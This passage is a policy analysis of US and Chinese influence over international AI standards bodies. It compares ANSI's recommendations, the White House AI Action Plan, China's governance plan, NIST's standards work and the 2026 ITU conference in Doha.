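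The sums are also too small to change this. Spread evenly, $5 million over five years is $1 million a year. If each meeting cost $100,000, NIST could pay at most $50,000 of that, so the programme could support a useful 20 meetings a year before administrative costs. But the same $1 million would pay for just over three engineers at ITIF's upper estimate.

NIST would also measure the wrong things under the pilot. From the third year, it would have to tell Congress whether the grants had improved the hosting of meetings in the United States, who received the grants, and where attendees came from. The attendance data could at least show whether visas were keeping foreigners away. But the bills do not require NIST to report whether more Americans became project leaders or whether newcomers were still taking part a year later, which would be better evidence that the grants had lowered the barriers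 ANSI described.

NIST's wider budget matters more than any of these grants. In 2024 ITIF wrote that NIST had a growing workload, including a new AI Safety Institute, and close to $300 million in earmarks, money that Congress had set aside for particular projects. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NIST by $325 million for fiscal year 2026. The proposed cut, which Congress could reject, was 325 times the average yearly cost of the $5 million pilot. Losing even a few of the NIST staff who work in SC 42 could reduce US influence there by more than a subsidised meeting would add.

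## What does the AI Action Plan say about international standards bodies, and does ANSI agree?

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the State and Commerce departments to counter authoritarian influence in international standard-setting bodies. ANSI also wants a strong American presence in those bodies. It welcomed the plan's attention to standards but did not repeat what the White House wrote about China.

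### ANSI's advice before the plan

ANSI sent its advice on 14 March 2025, after the White House asked the public what the plan should contain. ANSI recommended giving priority to standards work led by the private sector and open to everyone affected, including government. It wanted agencies to coordinate with each other and to give their experts "continuous support" for participating in and leading standards committees. Of the four requests ANSI had made in 2021 and 2022, it repeated only this one. It did not ask for grants, a wider tax credit or relief from export controls.

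ANSI also favoured starting with standards that apply across many industries, covering terminology, the structure of data systems, safety and security, and bias. Once these exist, committees can write standards for particular uses more quickly. An annex lists 27 standards developers already working on AI in their fields, including dentistry, nuclear power and pharmacy.

ANSI did not mention China in the letter. The White House had asked how to sustain American leadership in AI, which gave ANSI an obvious opening to raise the subject. ANSI instead wrote that broader participation in ISO and IEC helps AI standards meet the needs of different regions, which is close to what it had told NIST in 2021.

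### The item on Chinese influence

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) discusses international bodies in one paragraph and one recommended action, under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It names six bodies that have proposed frameworks or strategies for AI: the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. China does not belong to the OECD or the G7. The plan adds "and others", but does not name ISO or IEC. Of the six, only the ITU does work much like that of ISO and IEC, and its members are governments.

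Those two are probably on the list because only one of the White House's three complaints is about China. The other two are that too many of these efforts have promoted burdensome regulation, and that they have promoted vague codes of conduct that conflict with American values. The complaint about China is that Chinese companies have influenced these efforts while "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance". The White House does not name a company, a standard or a committee, or say whether any of these attempts succeeded. In ISO and IEC, a separate committee on biometrics handles most facial recognition work, so even a well-documented case might be weak evidence about SC 42.

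The AI Action Plan recommends that the State and Commerce departments use the US position in "international diplomatic and standard-setting bodies" to argue for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. That wording is broad enough to include ISO and IEC, but ANSI and its advisory groups hold the US position there, and the recommendation does not mention them. Commerce can contribute through NIST's experts, while State has no comparable role. The recommendation includes no funding, deadline or way to measure whether Chinese influence has fallen.

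### How the letter and the plan compare

| | ANSI's letter, March 2025 | The White House's plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Private sector, with agencies as one participant among many | Agencies lead most of the standards actions, working with industry |
| First priorities | Standards that apply across industries | Standards for sectors such as healthcare, energy and agriculture; secure data centres; incident response |
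| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Build on it | Remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion |
| Agency experts | Steady support for taking part and leading | No provision in the item on international bodies |
| International bodies | Broad participation makes standards more useful | Advocate American values and counter authoritarian influence |
| China | Not mentioned | Named in the heading, with an allegation about its companies |

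ANSI and the White House agree on quite a lot. Both want standards for data quality, security and risk management, and both want NIST to bring industry and researchers together. They disagree more about the order of work, since ANSI wanted general standards first and the White House started with particular sectors. The White House also put defence and intelligence agencies, together with NIST, in charge of new standards for high-security data centres. This departs from ANSI's advice less than it may seem, because the government would be the main customer for those data centres.

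ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), a friendly public response published the same day as the plan, highlights five areas in which the plan relies on standards. Under "International standardization", ANSI quotes the recommended action, including the words about authoritarian influence, but leaves out the plan's heading and its sentence about Chinese companies. Someone who read only ANSI's response would not learn that the item was about China.

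NIST made a similar cut in its March 2026 presentation on AI standards, quoting the item without the list of bodies or the three complaints. Elsewhere in the slides, however, NIST said it aimed to combat "adversaries' growing influence" and invited Americans to help form coalitions against "ill-founded work".

These omissions are weak evidence that ANSI disagrees, because a short notice has to leave things out and ANSI has reason to be tactful about China. ANSI seems to share the White House's aim of greater US influence, but it has not publicly accepted the claim about Chinese companies. It moved closer to the White House's position in January 2026, when it complained about "some governments."

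### China's plan, three days later

Premier Li Qiang announced China's Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the 13-point plan supports dialogue among national standards bodies and work through the ITU, ISO and IEC. The White House plan names neither ISO nor IEC. China's plan also calls for faster work on standards for security, industrial uses and ethics, and offers developing countries help with computing infrastructure. On the same day, China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai.

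ANSI wrote that China's plan reflected the country's ambition to shape global AI governance "amid intensifying technological competition", but did not call this a threat. It translated the plan for its members, some of whom will have to respond to the resulting proposals in committees.

On bias in AI systems, ANSI's advice was closer to China's plan than to the White House's. Both ANSI and China wanted standards work to address it. The White House was concerned mainly with ideological bias, and it ordered NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. An agency following that order and a company following ANSI's advice could disagree over a draft standard, and they would have to resolve the disagreement in the advisory group before the United States could vote.

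The cooperative language in China's plan cannot settle what China's ultimate aims are. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a collection of short comments on the two plans, Graham Brookie argued that China ultimately wants to replace the current international order with one centred on state control.

People's Daily's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026) reported that nearly 400 Chinese experts had registered for AI work in ISO and IEC. The figure is less informative without an American equivalent, and registered experts may not be active. Still, ANSI had asked Washington to support this kind of sustained presence among federal agencies.

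### Fewer diplomats, more exports

Kenton Thibaut, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, welcomed the aim of countering China in international bodies but doubted that the administration could achieve it. The State Department was facing deep staff cuts, including the loss of people who knew these bodies well. By contrast, Thibaut said, China had spent years building coalitions of developing countries to vote with it at the UN. Trisha Ray, also of the Atlantic Council, argued that the administration undervalued the power to set an agenda, which includes keeping subjects off it.

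The United States was also leaving some international bodies. The day before the White House published the plan, the State Department announced that the country would leave UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science, which adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against it (AP, 2026).

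This criticism applies much better to the UN and the ITU than to SC 42. Cuts at NIST would do more damage to US work in SC 42 than cuts at the State Department. Votes on a UN panel are also a poor predictor of how national standards organisations will vote on a technical draft. But the United States also needs more than one ally to get a standard through SC 42.

The administration argues that market share matters more than committee work. The White House wrote in the plan's introduction that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. It proposed that the Commerce Department gather packages of American chips, models, software and applications for export, and that agencies help arrange deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in GovCIO's *White House Science Chief* that the United States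 should "make the entire world run on our American AI stack".

This argument is plausible because a hospital or ministry that builds on an American cloud service writes its software to fit that company's interfaces. Its suppliers do the same, and switching later becomes expensive. If enough buyers make the same choice, a committee that takes up the subject will be under pressure to standardize what they already use. The argument is strongest for technical connections, such as the protocols AI agents use to work with other software. NIST notes that developers sometimes create these protocols outside formal standards bodies.

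The argument is weaker for most SC 42 standards. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, applies whichever country's model an organisation runs. If a government bases its rules on that standard, American exporters have to meet those rules regardless of how many chips they have sold. Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told People's Daily that the data quality standard China led, ISO/IEC 5259-4, had become an important technical reference for assessing compliance with EU rules on AI. He has an interest in saying so, and "reference" could mean very little. But if he is partly right, China gained some influence over European practice without Europe buying Chinese AI.

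China can also use exports to spread its standards. The White House argued that open models, which anyone can download and modify, could become global standards in some areas of business and research. By late 2026 the best of these models were Chinese. Thibaut pointed out that Huawei already sells governments complete AI packages, often with financing and training that promotes Chinese approaches to governing technology. According to People's Daily, China is also translating 78 of its national AI standards into 12 languages, partly because its companies struggle with different rules abroad. China is therefore pursuing sales and committee work together, which seems better than relying on either alone.

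### What NIST has done since

NIST launched its main new method for AI standards, the "zero drafts" pilot, in March 2025, four months before the White House published the plan. NIST hopes that drafting standards in public before a committee takes them up will save time and bring in people who would never join a committee.

NIST chose two topics from a list of four. The draft on the first, with templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets, came out in July 2026 and was open for comment until 16 September. The second, on testing and evaluating AI systems, was still an outline. Because NIST chose topics partly to avoid overlap with existing standards projects, it set aside a proposed map of AI concepts and terms, even though terminology was among ANSI's priorities.

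A zero draft could let the United States choose a standard's subject and write its first text, as China did with 5259-4. But NIST cannot submit one directly to SC 42. The US advisory group would normally have to support the proposal, and the members would then vote on it as usual. NIST also expects standards bodies to change its drafts. ANSI seems comfortable with the method, since it included zero drafts in a session on faster standards development at its 2026 Innovation Summit, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

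A newer programme is closer to the plan's language. In early 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims for the initiative. The first covers both industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, and the other two are open-source protocols and research on the security and identity of agents. Industry still sets the standards, so ANSI has little reason to object.

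NIST's everyday work in ISO and IEC looks much less like a campaign against China. In March 2026 NIST listed 15 projects or series it was contributing to, 14 of them in SC 42 or its joint groups. One, on measuring the performance of machine-learning systems, is in the working group that a Chinese expert leads. Another, ISO/IEC 25568, covers addressing risks in generative AI systems, and its title closely matches that of China's proposal on generative AI. If they are the same project, as seems likely, American government experts are helping to write a standard that China proposed. Taking part is also a practical way to limit Chinese influence, because working group members can change the text before it comes to a vote.

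NIST also has a new director, Arvind Raman, a Purdue University engineer whom the Senate confirmed in May 2026. At his hearing that March, he called American leadership in standards "vitally important" and warned that a vacuum would let in standards based on "state-based ideas", according to Nextgov's *NIST director nominee commits to support AI standards-setting, manufacturing* (2026). He also said he would "proudly play" the role of bringing industry and government together on a common AI standard. In *Statement of Arvind Raman* (2026), he promised to champion "trusted technology standards globally" and to help deliver the AI Action Plan. In these statements he did not commit to a number of experts, a travel budget or a particular committee. His warning about a vacuum still helps ANSI, because the obvious way to fill one is to send more people.

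### The ITU conference in Doha

The clearest diplomatic action came in Doha in November 2026, at the conference where ITU members set the organization's agenda every four years. The United States proposed rewriting the AI resolution that the United States itself had helped to propose in 2022. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a post by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, the new text would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and barred ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Five other proposals, including one from China, India and Vietnam, asked for what Rutkowski considered modest changes.

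With its proposal, the United States tried to shrink the ITU's role in AI rather than win arguments inside it. That makes some sense for a government that thinks China is stronger in the ITU than in ISO or IEC. It could also leave more of the work to organisations in which ANSI represents the United States. But countries that want help with AI governance, many of them developing countries, might then turn to China.

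The public record does not show whether the United States succeeded. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reported that ITU members agreed to promote secure and interoperable AI, support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills. The ITU therefore kept a role in AI standards, but these priorities do not mention AI regulation or ethics, so the United States may have got part of what it wanted. Of the 179 countries at the conference, 158 signed the provisional text. Only authorised ITU users can read it, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

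The United States did well in the ITU elections. Doreen Bogdan-Martin won a second term as secretary-general, and the country won seats on the council and the radio regulations board. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) credits cooperation between Europe and the Trump administration, which counts against the view that staff cuts had left American diplomacy helpless. However, Bogdan-Martin had no opponent, and China also won seats on both bodies.

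China's position looks stronger at the lower levels, where members draft the standards. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* reports that a state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's effort on AI evaluation, and that the ITU's group on robots and other "embodied" AI also has Chinese leadership. Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said of his Chinese colleagues, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves." American companies could send more engineers to those groups, but the White House's item on Chinese influence includes no help with the cost.
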